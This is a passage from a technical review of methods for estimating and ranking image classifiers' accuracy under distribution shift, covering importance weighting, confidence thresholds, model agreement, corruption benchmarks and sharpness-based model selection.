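Jahan's results on identifying the type of fault are more worrying for learned diagnosis in general. The classifier chose among four types, and its balanced accuracy was 46.9% when its training data included other runs of the same programs, but 27.9% on new programs, where chance is 25%. In a version with six types, the classifier still reached 41% after Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, so it was largely recognising programs and the faults common in them. Both of MD tree's main pools consist of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same grid of settings, so its 87.7%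 is closer to a result on familiar programs than to one on new ones.

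## The view that unlabelled test data should be used

Validation error contains no information about the shifted data, so analysing the validation set further cannot correct that error for a shift. People who hold this view look for the information in the test inputs, which are often available long before their labels. A hospital that installs a tumour detector, for example, has thousands of its own tissue slides, even if no pathologist has marked the tumours on them. Researchers have used such inputs to reweight validation examples, and to measure a model's confidence on the new data and how often different models agree there. Each method also needs an assumption about how labels relate to inputs after the shift.

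### Importance weighting for input shift

Suppose a classifier of road scenes misclassifies 5% of daytime photographs and 30% of night-time ones. Validation error is 10% if night-time photographs make up 20% of the validation set, but test error is 20% if they make up 60% of the test set. A practitioner can work out the test error without test labels by weighting each night-time validation photograph by 3 (60/20) and each daytime one by 0.5 (40/80).

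In general, each validation example gets a weight equal to the density of its input in the test data, $q(x)$, divided by its density in the training distribution, $p(x)$. The weighted validation error is

$$\hat R_w(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Its expected value is the test error, because $p(x)$ cancels:

$$\int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb E[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x]\,p(x)\,dx=\int \mathbb E[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x]\,q(x)\,dx=R_Q(f).$$

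The last step is valid only under pure input shift.

In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) applied these weights to cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the validation set. Their proof covers any loss, model and training method. In one simulation, they fitted straight lines to a curve, with most training inputs near 1 and most test inputs near 2, and used validation to choose one training setting. The average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation, 0.077 with weights, and 0.069 when they chose the setting by the test error itself, so the weights removed nearly all the regret. The results were only slightly worse when they estimated the densities, using 100 unlabelled inputs for the test density.

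The method fails if the test data contain inputs that the training distribution never produces. For example, if the validation set has no night-time photographs, no weighting can make up for their absence. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore claim to handle only "weak" extrapolation, into regions with few training examples.

Even when the distributions overlap slightly, a few examples with huge weights can determine the estimate. The number of examples that effectively contribute is roughly $n$ divided by the average squared weight, which was about ten for the 150 examples in the simulation. The problem grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If two normal distributions differ by one standard deviation in every dimension, then in one dimension 10,000 validation examples are equivalent to about 3,700, in three dimensions to about 500, and in ten dimensions to less than one. Images have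 thousands of dimensions, and a set of clear photographs may contain nothing like a heavily blurred one.

One remedy is to estimate weights for a few groups that matter to the model's errors, such as day and night, instead of for every possible input. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions this approach but notes that most research on estimating performance assumes a single, known kind of change. A hospital might start to see older patients just as a software fault begins to record some ages wrongly. Weighting by age would then treat the false ages as real.

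### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability for each class, and the highest of these is its confidence. Averaging the confidence over unlabelled test data is a simple way to estimate accuracy, but modern networks tend to be overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the validation labels to correct for this:

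1. Compute the model's confidence $s(x)$ on every validation example.
2. Choose the threshold $t$ so that the share of validation examples with $s(x)<t$ equals the validation error.
3. Report the share of test examples with $s(x)<t$ as the estimated test error.

In an invented example, a model has a validation error of 10%, and its confidence is distributed as follows:

| Confidence | Share of validation images | Share of test images |
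|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 10% | 28% |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 20% | 32% |
| Above 0.90 | 70% | 40% |

The threshold is 0.60, so the estimated test error is 28%. ATC assumes that correct predictions below the threshold are as common as wrong predictions above it. The choice of threshold guarantees this on the validation data but not on the test data.

Another rule can give a different estimate from the same outputs. If the average confidence in the three rows is 50%, 80% and 98%, overall confidence falls from 89.6% on the validation images to 78.8% on the test images. The difference of confidences method adds this 10.8-point fall to the validation error, giving an estimated test error of 20.8%.

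Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across many shifts, but its errors were large when the test data contained new subgroups of the familiar classes. Confidence also helps little when a model relies on a spurious feature. In the earlier two-feature example, a model that uses only the spurious feature would be 90% confident before and after the shift, so a method based on confidence would estimate an error of 10% when the true error is 60%.

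### Agreement on the line

Comparing a model's predictions with those of a second model can reveal a change in the data that the first model's confidence does not. In the same example, a model that relies on the core feature agrees with the one that relies on the spurious feature on 74% of validation cases but only 44% of shifted cases. This drop shows that the data have changed, but not which model is wrong.

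*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses agreement between networks to estimate their accuracy on shifted data. For many pairs of networks, Baek and colleagues plotted agreement on shifted data against agreement on the original data, using the probit scale. Where the networks' accuracies fell on a line, their agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Because agreement can be measured without labels, a practitioner can fit the line to agreements and then use it to estimate shifted accuracy from validation accuracy.

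For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84% of the original data and 70% of the shifted data, and another pair on 95% and 84%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.72 and an offset of −0.19. A network with 92% validation accuracy has a probit of 1.405, which the line converts to 0.821, or about 79% accuracy on the shifted data. The estimated error is therefore about 21%, compared with a validation error of 8%.

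A more accurate version also uses each network's own agreements on the shifted data. For networks $h$ and $h'$, let $A$ and $A'$ be the probits of their validation accuracies, and let $G_P$ and $G_Q$ be the probits of their agreement on the original and shifted data. If accuracy and agreement share a line with slope $a$, the average probit of the two networks' shifted accuracies is

$$G_Q+a\left(\frac{A+A'}{2}-G_P\right).$$

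Each pair of networks gives one such equation. With at least three networks, a least-squares fit estimates each network's accuracy. The table compares the two lines and gives the average estimation errors, in percentage points, of this version and of ATC.

| Shifted test data | Accuracy: slope | Accuracy: $R^2$ | Agreement: slope | Agreement: $R^2$ | Error of agreement method | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
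| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.857 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | 0.995 | 0.870 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

On CIFAR-10.2, the estimates were poor because the two lines had different slopes, even though both fitted almost perfectly. The ATC figures are also somewhat too favourable, because the researchers calculated each with and without an extra calibration step and kept the better result. A user without test labels could not have known which to keep.

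Agreement should be scattered wherever accuracy is, because if two models' accuracies differ by 45 points, one must be right and the other wrong in at least 45% of cases, so they agree on at most 55%. On Camelyon17, the networks with a validation error of 5% have errors ranging from 5% to 50% at the new hospital. Any two of these networks agree on at least 90% of the validation data. At the new hospital, two of the best still agree on at least 90%, but one of the best and one of the worst agree on at most 55%, so no line can fit both pairs.

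Unlabelled test data gives practitioners a warning that validation data cannot provide. If the agreements between models do not fall close to a line, practitioners should not trust the ranking by validation error. A clear line is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because models that all followed the same spurious feature would agree perfectly before and after the shift, even if their accuracy fell from 90% to 40%.

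The matching slopes also lack an explanation. They appear for neural networks but not for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers or linear models, even though the accuracies of all these models follow the same line. However, the method doesn't require a large collection of separately trained networks. With saved copies from a single training run, the average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

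### Why no method works for every shift

The same unlabelled data can be consistent with different error rates. In another invented example, half the patients in a validation set are ill. A blood marker is present in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and a classifier labels everyone with the marker ill. It misses the illness in 5% of all patients and raises a false alarm for 15%, so validation error is 20%. At a new clinic, 36% of patients have the marker, compared with 60% in the validation set.

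One explanation is input shift. Patients with the marker would still have a 75% chance of being ill, and those without it a 12.5% chance, so the classifier's error would be $0.36\times25+0.64\times12.5=17\%$. The other explanation is label shift, with only 10% of the new patients ill. The marker would again be present in $0.1\times90+0.9\times30=36\%$ of patients, but the error would be 28%, nearly all of it false alarms. Importance weighting gives an error estimate of 17% in both cases.

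Data from more patients would only make the 36% estimate more precise. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this argument about methods that give a set of possible labels for each input. If nothing restricts the shift, more unlabelled inputs cannot reveal how the labels arose, so the classifier's error in the clinic could be anything from 0 to 100%.

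Garg and colleagues prove that, without such restrictions, identifying a classifier's accuracy on the test data is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier for that data. The classical bound on test error has the same limitation. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the bound's joint-error term, $\lambda$, generally cannot be estimated without test labels.

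These methods can still be useful despite this argument, because real shifts may be much more regular than the worst case. How regular they are is an empirical question, and a method's success on one kind of shift is weak evidence that it will work on another.

### ODP-Bench

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured Spearman's rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, so the results show how well the methods rank models, not how well they estimate the level of error. Many earlier studies had compared only models with the same architecture and found correlations above 0.95. Yu and colleagues mixed architectures, as a practitioner would when choosing a model.

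The table includes four of the strongest methods. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model gives the same answer to altered copies of an image. COTT, a form of optimal transport, compares the predicted classes on the test data with the true class proportions in the validation data. The last column shows how many of the ten methods have a correlation above 0.7.

| Shifted test data | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Methods above 0.7 |
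|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.818 | 0.990 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.790 | 0.839 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.845 | 0.986 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.299 | 0.955 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.540 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.296 | −0.637 | −0.513 | 0.668 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.194 | −0.883 | 1 |
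| CelebA (faces) | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0.027 | −0.825 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 | −0.853 | 1 |

The methods did best on corrupted images, which earlier studies had used most. Even the high correlations are hard to interpret, because the ten methods do not include validation accuracy. Validation accuracy alone ranks models well on ImageNet-V2, so a correlation of 0.993 there does not show that the unlabelled data added anything.

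The last three datasets have strong spurious correlations, and their test data contain only the group on which models usually do worst. In CelebA, for instance, most blond people in the training data are women, but the test images are all of blond men. Models classify these men as not blond, often with high confidence. Yu and colleagues therefore blame the spurious correlations.

COTT's strongly negative correlations likely have another cause. Each of these test groups has only one true label, so a perfect model would predict a single class throughout. The class proportions in its predictions would differ greatly from those in the validation data, so COTT would give it a poor score.

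Yu and colleagues tested whether methods also fail on a single class without a strong spurious correlation. They evaluated one class at a time on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Average correlations were between 0.637 and 0.786. But they tried only five methods, not including COTT, so the test supports their explanation only for ATC, agreement and neighbourhood invariance. The CelebA results are also imprecise because they come from only 180 test images and 30 models.

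Some methods succeeded where the best-known ones failed. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) ranked 45 other models on Camelyon17. The correlation was 0.111 for ATC and 0.772 for the nuclear norm, which rewards predictions that are both confident and spread across the classes. ODP-Bench shows a similar contrast, with 0.296 for ATC and 0.632 for the nuclear norm. Without labels, however, a user has no reliable way to tell which method will succeed on a new dataset.

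A score can also track one model's accuracy across many test sets without correctly ranking different models on the same test set. *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure based on a classifier's raw outputs. Its average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.989 for single networks tested on many corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. In ODP-Bench, which compares different networks, the correlation was −0.832 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.535 on CheXpert, so reversing the score's sign would improve the ranking on CIFAR-10-C but worsen it on CheXpert.

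More recent work adds information from outside the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine the predictions of the model under test with those of CLIP, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. They then estimate error from how closely the model's predictions match the combined ones, using a threshold set on validation data, as in ATC. Their estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for COTT, the next best method. Replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, raised the average error to 7.32, an increase larger than the method's lead over COTT.

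A small labelled test sample would be a strong alternative to unlabelled data. If a model's true error is 25%, labelling 30 random test examples and counting the mistakes gives an estimate that is off by about 6.3 percentage points on average. With 100 labels, this falls to 3.5 points. Neither estimate needs an assumption about the kind of shift.

### Corruption and class imbalance together

Peng and colleagues estimated accuracy by fitting a straight line between their measure and a network's true accuracy on artificially altered, labelled images. They tested the measure on data that were both corrupted and imbalanced, using CIFAR-10-C images at the second of five severities and removing some so that class sizes fell exponentially from one class to the next. This is the reverse of CIFAR-10-LT, where only the training data are long-tailed.

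The estimates stayed accurate at imbalance ratios of up to 2.5 but became much less accurate at 5 and 10. (Peng and colleagues report these ratios as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 because they divide the smallest class by the largest.) Even a ratio of 10 is mild compared with the 100 common in long-tailed training sets. Peng and colleagues suggest estimating the new class proportions as a possible remedy.

Deng and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer. Average confidence and difference of confidences tracked accuracy at every class imbalance ratio up to 10. Measures that combine confidence with the spread of predictions were reliable only up to about 2.5, including the nuclear norm, which did well on Camelyon17. Measures of spread alone did poorly throughout. Measures that score an even spread higher mark down a model that correctly recognises that most images belong to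 a few classes.

Imbalanced training data causes a different problem, because models become overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Suppose 90% of a model's validation predictions are for a common class, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 92%. The other 10% are for a rare class, with 60% confidence and 87% accuracy. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 91.5%, so the model seems well calibrated. If the test predictions are split evenly between the two classes, and confidence and accuracy within each class stay the same, average confidence puts accuracy at 77.5%, but the true accuracy is 89.5%.

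Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. The method estimates a model's performance by calibrating each class separately and combining several confidence scores. It reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks compared with the best earlier methods, but it still needs enough labelled validation examples of every class. At an imbalance ratio of 100 in CIFAR-10-LT, a validation set of 1,000 images would contain about four from the smallest class.

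## Whether model rankings survive image corruption

The ranking of networks on clear photographs holds up well in fog, snow and changed brightness, but much less well under random noise. Corrupted images are the simplest shift on which people who hold the four views disagree. Those who trust validation error expect the best network on clear photographs to stay at or near the top in fog and noise. Those who worry about underspecification expect the ranking to hold for some corruptions and fail for others. Those who study the loss landscape hope to use sharpness to identify the networks that cope best.

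### The first results on ImageNet-C

When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019, they tested seven networks trained only on clean images. The table gives each network's clean error and its mean corruption error, which compares its errors with AlexNet's. The last three columns give the same comparison for single types of corruption. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Fog | Gaussian noise | Pixelation |
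|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 66 | 80 | 77 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 69 | 82 | 85 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 75 | 89 | 102 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 78 | 87 | 80 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 84 | 97 | 107 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 97 | 107 | 109 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

ResNet-50 has the lowest clean error of the seven networks and makes the fewest mistakes on each of the 15 corruptions, so choosing by clean error picks the best network every time. Of the 21 pairs of networks, 19 keep the same order when ranked by mean score across the corruptions instead of clean error. All 21 pairs keep their order in fog, but only 16 do under pixelation, where AlexNet makes fewer mistakes than VGG-19 even though its clean error is 16 points higher. However, this is an easy test because the networks' clean errors span 20 points.

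Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a relative score, which counts only the errors that corruption adds. For network $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error at severity $s$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}(f)-E_{\rm clean}(f)\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})-E_{\rm clean}(\text{AlexNet})\big)}.$$

By this relative score, networks hardly became more robust between AlexNet and ResNet, and may have become slightly less so. Suppose corruption raises an old network's error from 40% to 80% and a new network's from 24% to 65%. The new network's error on corrupted images is 81% of the old one's, but its relative score is 103%, because corruption adds 41 points instead of 40. The relative score is useful for studying how corruption affects a network, but the new network is still the better choice because it makes fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images.

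### Recent corruption benchmarks

Researchers still use mean corruption error, but they now compute it on more test sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports it for ImageNet-C and two later collections, one with 10 further corruptions and one with 12 that imitate effects of three-dimensional scenes. It also applies the original 15 corruptions to ImageNet-V2.

The most informative recent results on ranking come from *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which tested vision-language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions with images altered in 133 ways. The paper reports each model's average drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy it gains from seeing the image. Multiplying that share by the gain gives the drop, and subtracting the drop from the accuracy on unaltered images gives the average accuracy on altered ones. The table lists this average for nine models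 on MMBench, the set that depends more on vision, along with each model's accuracy under its most harmful alteration.

| Model | Unaltered images | Average of 133 alterations | Most harmful alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 87.7% | 60.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 85.8% | 57.4% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 86.1% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 86.5% | 62.1% |
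| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 86.3% | 54.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 83.9% | 57.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 82.8% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 82.5% | 53.2% |

On MMBench, the model with the highest accuracy on unaltered images also has the highest average accuracy on altered ones, and 30 of the 36 pairs of models keep their order. The five reversals are all between models whose original scores differ by at most 0.7 points, which is too close to separate with 869 questions. The top model also stays the same on the other set of questions, MMMU-Pro, where InternVL3.5-14B leads with 42.0% before alteration and about 41.2% after.

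The average combines a few very harmful alterations with many harmless ones. Enlarging the image by resampling, for example, lowered some models' accuracy by up to 34 points. Severity labels are a poor guide to harm. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. In the worst case, the small Qwen3-VL-4B does best, but it beats the model with the highest original accuracy by only 0.8 points. These models also trained on large datasets of their own, so their accuracy on unaltered questions is not strictly validation accuracy.

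*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another benchmark, MMRobust-Bench, which found only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy. If robustness there means the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps, the correlation can be weak even when the ranking hardly changes. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), for example, a model called ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance under common corruptions and ZACH-ViT kept 92%, but ZACH-ViT ranked first on both clean and corrupted images. With those shares, ABMIL would do better on corrupted images only if its clean performance were more than about 96% of ZACH-ViT's.

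### How well clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy

Miller and colleagues tested many more networks than Hendrycks and Dietterich and fitted a separate line for each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. The quality of the fit varies greatly between corruptions. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of model pairs that keep their order, calculated from each $R^2$ by assuming that the accuracies are jointly normal on the probit scale. Under that assumption, Kendall's coefficient is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{R^2}$ when the line slopes upward.

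| Corruption of CIFAR-10 images | $R^2$ | Pairs that keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.990 | 97% |
| Brightness | 0.940 | 92% |
| Gaussian noise, independent in every pixel | 0.44 | 73% |
| Gaussian noise with the covariance of the images | 0.93 | 91% |

Snow, frost, defocus blur and elastic distortion also have fits of about 0.94 or better. So do spatter and saturation, two of the four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning. Changes in training settings did not move networks off the line for fog, as with CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues found no linear trend for several other corruptions.

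Even under independent Gaussian noise, validation accuracy helps somewhat in ranking models, since guessing would order only half the pairs correctly. Among the few best candidates, it probably orders fewer than 73% of pairs correctly.

Many corruptions had a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason open. Most experiments on this subject use the small CIFAR-10 images, so they may make validation accuracy look less useful than it would be on larger photographs. Still, D'Amour and colleagues had used ImageNet-C as an example of underspecification, and Miller and colleagues agree that accuracy under some of its corruptions varies substantially among networks with similar clean accuracy.

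### Why independent noise breaks the line

Miller and colleagues explain the poor fit for noise by extending their two-class Gaussian model. The inputs now have a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that they vary more in some directions than in others. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)=\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}},$$

where $\mu$ and $-\mu$ are again the means of the two classes. Independent noise of variance $s^2$ in every pixel changes the covariance to $\Sigma+s^2I$ and leaves the means alone. The numerator stays the same and the denominator grows, so

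$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta+s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the factor by which noise shrinks the probit of the accuracy:

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)}=\sqrt{1+s^2\,\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}.$$

All classifiers lie on one line through the origin only if this factor is the same for every $\theta$. That happens when $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, because the fraction is then constant. Otherwise the factor is largest for classifiers that rely on directions in which the clean inputs vary little. If the added noise instead has covariance $k\Sigma$, the factor is $\sqrt{1+k}$ for every classifier, so they all lie on one line again.

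An invented example with two features shows how the ranking can reverse. The first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Independent noise adds a variance of 0.25 to each. The noise in the last column has the same total variance, but it is divided between the features in proportion to their variances.

| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | With independent noise | With matched noise |
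|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 84.1% | 81.4% | 79.3% |
| Second feature only | 97.7% | 65.3% | 94.9% |
| Both, in the best proportion for clean data | 98.7% | 68.7% | 96.6% |

The second feature is a weak signal with very little variation around it, so it is an excellent predictor on clean data, but independent noise obscures it. Training on clean data produces the classifier in the last row, which loses 30 points because it gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first.

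Photographs have a similar structure. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so most of the variation is in broad patches of light and colour, and little is in fine detail. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel adds the same variance to both, so it most harms a network that depends on fine detail.

Miller and colleagues checked the argument in a simulation with 500 inputs, of which 490 had a variance of 1/2 and ten had a variance of 1/200. The linear trend disappeared, and the classifiers that did best on noisy data were trained with a strong penalty on the squared length of $\theta$, which multiplies $s^2$ in the formula. They tested the argument on real images with the covariance-matched noise in the earlier table, which raised $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.93.

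The improved fit under matched noise is good evidence for the covariance argument, but it has another possible explanation. The two kinds of noise had similar magnitude, but they may not have made the images equally hard to classify. If the matched noise caused fewer mistakes, the networks would have stayed closer to their clean accuracies, and that alone would have improved the fit. The covariance argument also isn't a general rule for predicting which corruptions preserve rankings. Defocus blur removes fine detail and so changes the covariance unevenly, yet it still produces a clear linear trend.

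Noise also stands out in newer models. *SwordBench* (2026) applied 19 corruptions to images for CLIP and found that only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across versions of the model. The drop was visible from the third of five severity levels for Gaussian noise and from the fourth for shot noise. The experiment measured lost accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the versions' ranking changed.

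### Selecting networks without corrupted images

Nakai and colleagues tested model selection directly. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10: a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer ResNet, and Network in Network, an older convolutional design. They completed 12,975 training runs of 100 epochs each, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout rate, weight decay and random seed.

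They grouped these runs into candidate sets, each with one architecture, one group of training settings and one kind of shifted test data. Thirteen sets used CIFAR-10-C and 13 used CIFAR-10-P, which turns each test image into a short sequence of slightly altered versions. In every set, each selection rule picked one run without using any shifted images. The rules included 40 measures from earlier research as well as ordinary training and validation scores.

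The measure with the lowest average regret combines sharpness with how far training moved the parameters. It adds random noise to the trained parameters $\theta$ several times and multiplies the largest resulting rise in training loss by $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $\theta_0$ are the initial parameters and $d$ is their number. A low value means a flat solution close to its starting point. Another strong measure, the input gradient norm, describes how quickly the loss changes when the image changes slightly.

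The table gives mean normalised regret, where 0 is the best run in the set and 1 is the worst. The first column of results includes 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows how often each rule picked a run from the best fifth of its set.

| Selection rule | All 26 sets | CIFAR-10-C only | Picked from the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness times distance | 0.132 (0.084–0.188) | 0.160 | 58% |
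| Input gradient norm | 0.135 (0.088–0.189) | 0.149 | 65% |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 (0.111–0.255) | 0.170 | 58% |
| Training loss after training | 0.195 (0.122–0.275) | 0.232 | 50% |
| Random choice | 0.394 (0.360–0.426) | 0.425 | 20% |
| Validation loss | 0.435 (0.302–0.573) | 0.432 | 23% |

Choosing models by validation accuracy removed more than half of the regret of choosing at random. The best sharpness measure did slightly better on average, but its interval overlaps that of validation accuracy, and the two rules picked a model from the best fifth equally often. On CIFAR-10-C alone, they differ by only 0.010. The intervals are probably too narrow because they were computed as if the sets were independent, but many sets share trained networks.

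The sharpness measure's lead is partly luck, because it was the best of 40 measures on the same data used to rank them. The 12 measures in the sharpness family had regrets from 0.132 to 0.659, averaging 0.291. Someone who had chosen to use sharpness without knowing which version would do best would on average have done worse than someone who used validation accuracy.

The results also depended on architecture. For the ResNets, the most successful family of measures had an average regret of 0.307, compared with 0.364 for a random choice. Among these networks, Nakai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.45 between plain sharpness and the gap between training and clean test accuracy. The correlation was −0.28 with the accuracy lost between clean test images and CIFAR-10-P, so sharper ResNets tended to lose less accuracy.

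Severity may explain part of the disagreement between these results and the clear lines for fog. When Nakai and colleagues compared networks at one severity of CIFAR-10-C at a time, validation accuracy had a regret of 0.129 and 0.171 at the two mildest levels and between 0.331 and 0.365 at the other three. The regret of plain sharpness stayed between 0.049 and 0.138 at all five levels. The covariance argument predicts this pattern for noise, because the differences between classifiers grow with $s^2$. But four of the five levels had only four or five candidate sets, so the pattern needs confirmation.

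The advantage of sharpness, if it is real, also may not extend to corruptions such as fog or snow. The main correlation analysis used Gaussian noise for CIFAR-10-P, and a further experiment on transfer between the two benchmarks used it for both. Miller and colleagues found that the relation between clean and corrupted accuracy was among the weakest for Gaussian noise.

### Why validation accuracy and validation loss disagree

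Selecting models by validation loss was no better than choosing at random, although accuracy on the same validation images was useful. A likely cause is that loss depends on the model's confidence, while accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. The loss on an image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

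Suppose network A classifies 92% of validation images correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.99, and gives the correct class a probability of only 0.001 on the other 8%. Its cross-entropy loss is $0.92\times0.010+0.08\times6.908=0.56$. Network B classifies 88% correctly, with a probability of 0.9, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 on the other 12%. Its loss is $0.88\times0.105+0.12\times2.996=0.45$. B has the lower validation loss, even though it makes 50% more mistakes than A.

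Long training encourages overconfidence. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its outputs by a constant greater than 1 lowers the training loss further without changing any predictions. The same change raises the loss on validation images that the network misclassifies. Among networks that all fit the training data almost perfectly, the one with the lowest validation loss may therefore be the least confident rather than the most accurate.

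Validation error and validation loss are not interchangeable in claims about model selection. A developer who stops training or picks a checkpoint by validation loss uses a rule that failed in this experiment, even though validation error on the same images worked fairly well.

### The gap, the filter and sharpness

Nakai and colleagues scored the rules by the gap between training accuracy and shifted test accuracy, not by shifted accuracy itself. This choice interacts with their decision to keep only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01, a threshold they had not set in advance.

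A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$. Networks that pass the filter have an average training loss of at most 0.01, so they misclassify at most $0.01/0.693\approx1.4\%$ of the training images. The gap is shifted error minus training error, so for these networks it is within 1.4 percentage points of the shifted error. A small gap in the main analysis therefore means nearly the same thing as high shifted accuracy.

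Without the filter, all 12,975 runs are eligible. The regret of sharpness times distance falls to 0.071 (interval 0.038 to 0.114), while that of validation accuracy rises to 0.300 (interval 0.210 to 0.398). This larger advantage for sharpness may come from selecting networks that failed to train. A network that has learned nothing gets 10% of the ten-class training images right and 10% of the corrupted ones, so its gap is zero and it counts as an ideal choice even though it is useless. Sharpness times distance is also likely to favour such a network, because its parameters have barely moved.

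The filtered result is therefore the better evidence about accuracy on corrupted images, even though the threshold was chosen late. It shows that validation accuracy is useful on these corruptions, but not whether any sharpness measure is better.

### An experiment that would settle the point

A decisive test would score selection rules by how accurately the networks they pick classify corrupted images, separately for each corruption and severity. Researchers would train several hundred networks on clean images, including transformers and networks with modern data augmentation. Before looking at any results on corrupted images, they would fix the filter and the rules to compare: validation accuracy, validation loss and a single version of sharpness. They would report each rule's regret in percentage points, both for the whole pool and for the candidates within about one point of the best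 validation accuracy. The second group matters most in practice, and sharpness has the best chance of improving the choice there.

The comparison should include the corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich reserved for tuning. For example, a practitioner could pick the network with the fewest errors under speckle noise and check its rank under Gaussian noise. Nakai and colleagues took a less direct approach, using labelled results on one benchmark to choose a measure and then using that measure to select networks for the other. Going from CIFAR-10-C to CIFAR-10-P, the regret was 0.196, compared with 0.159 when they chose the measure by its results on clean data. Choosing the network itself on tuning corruptions could work better, and it does not require a theory of why networks fail.

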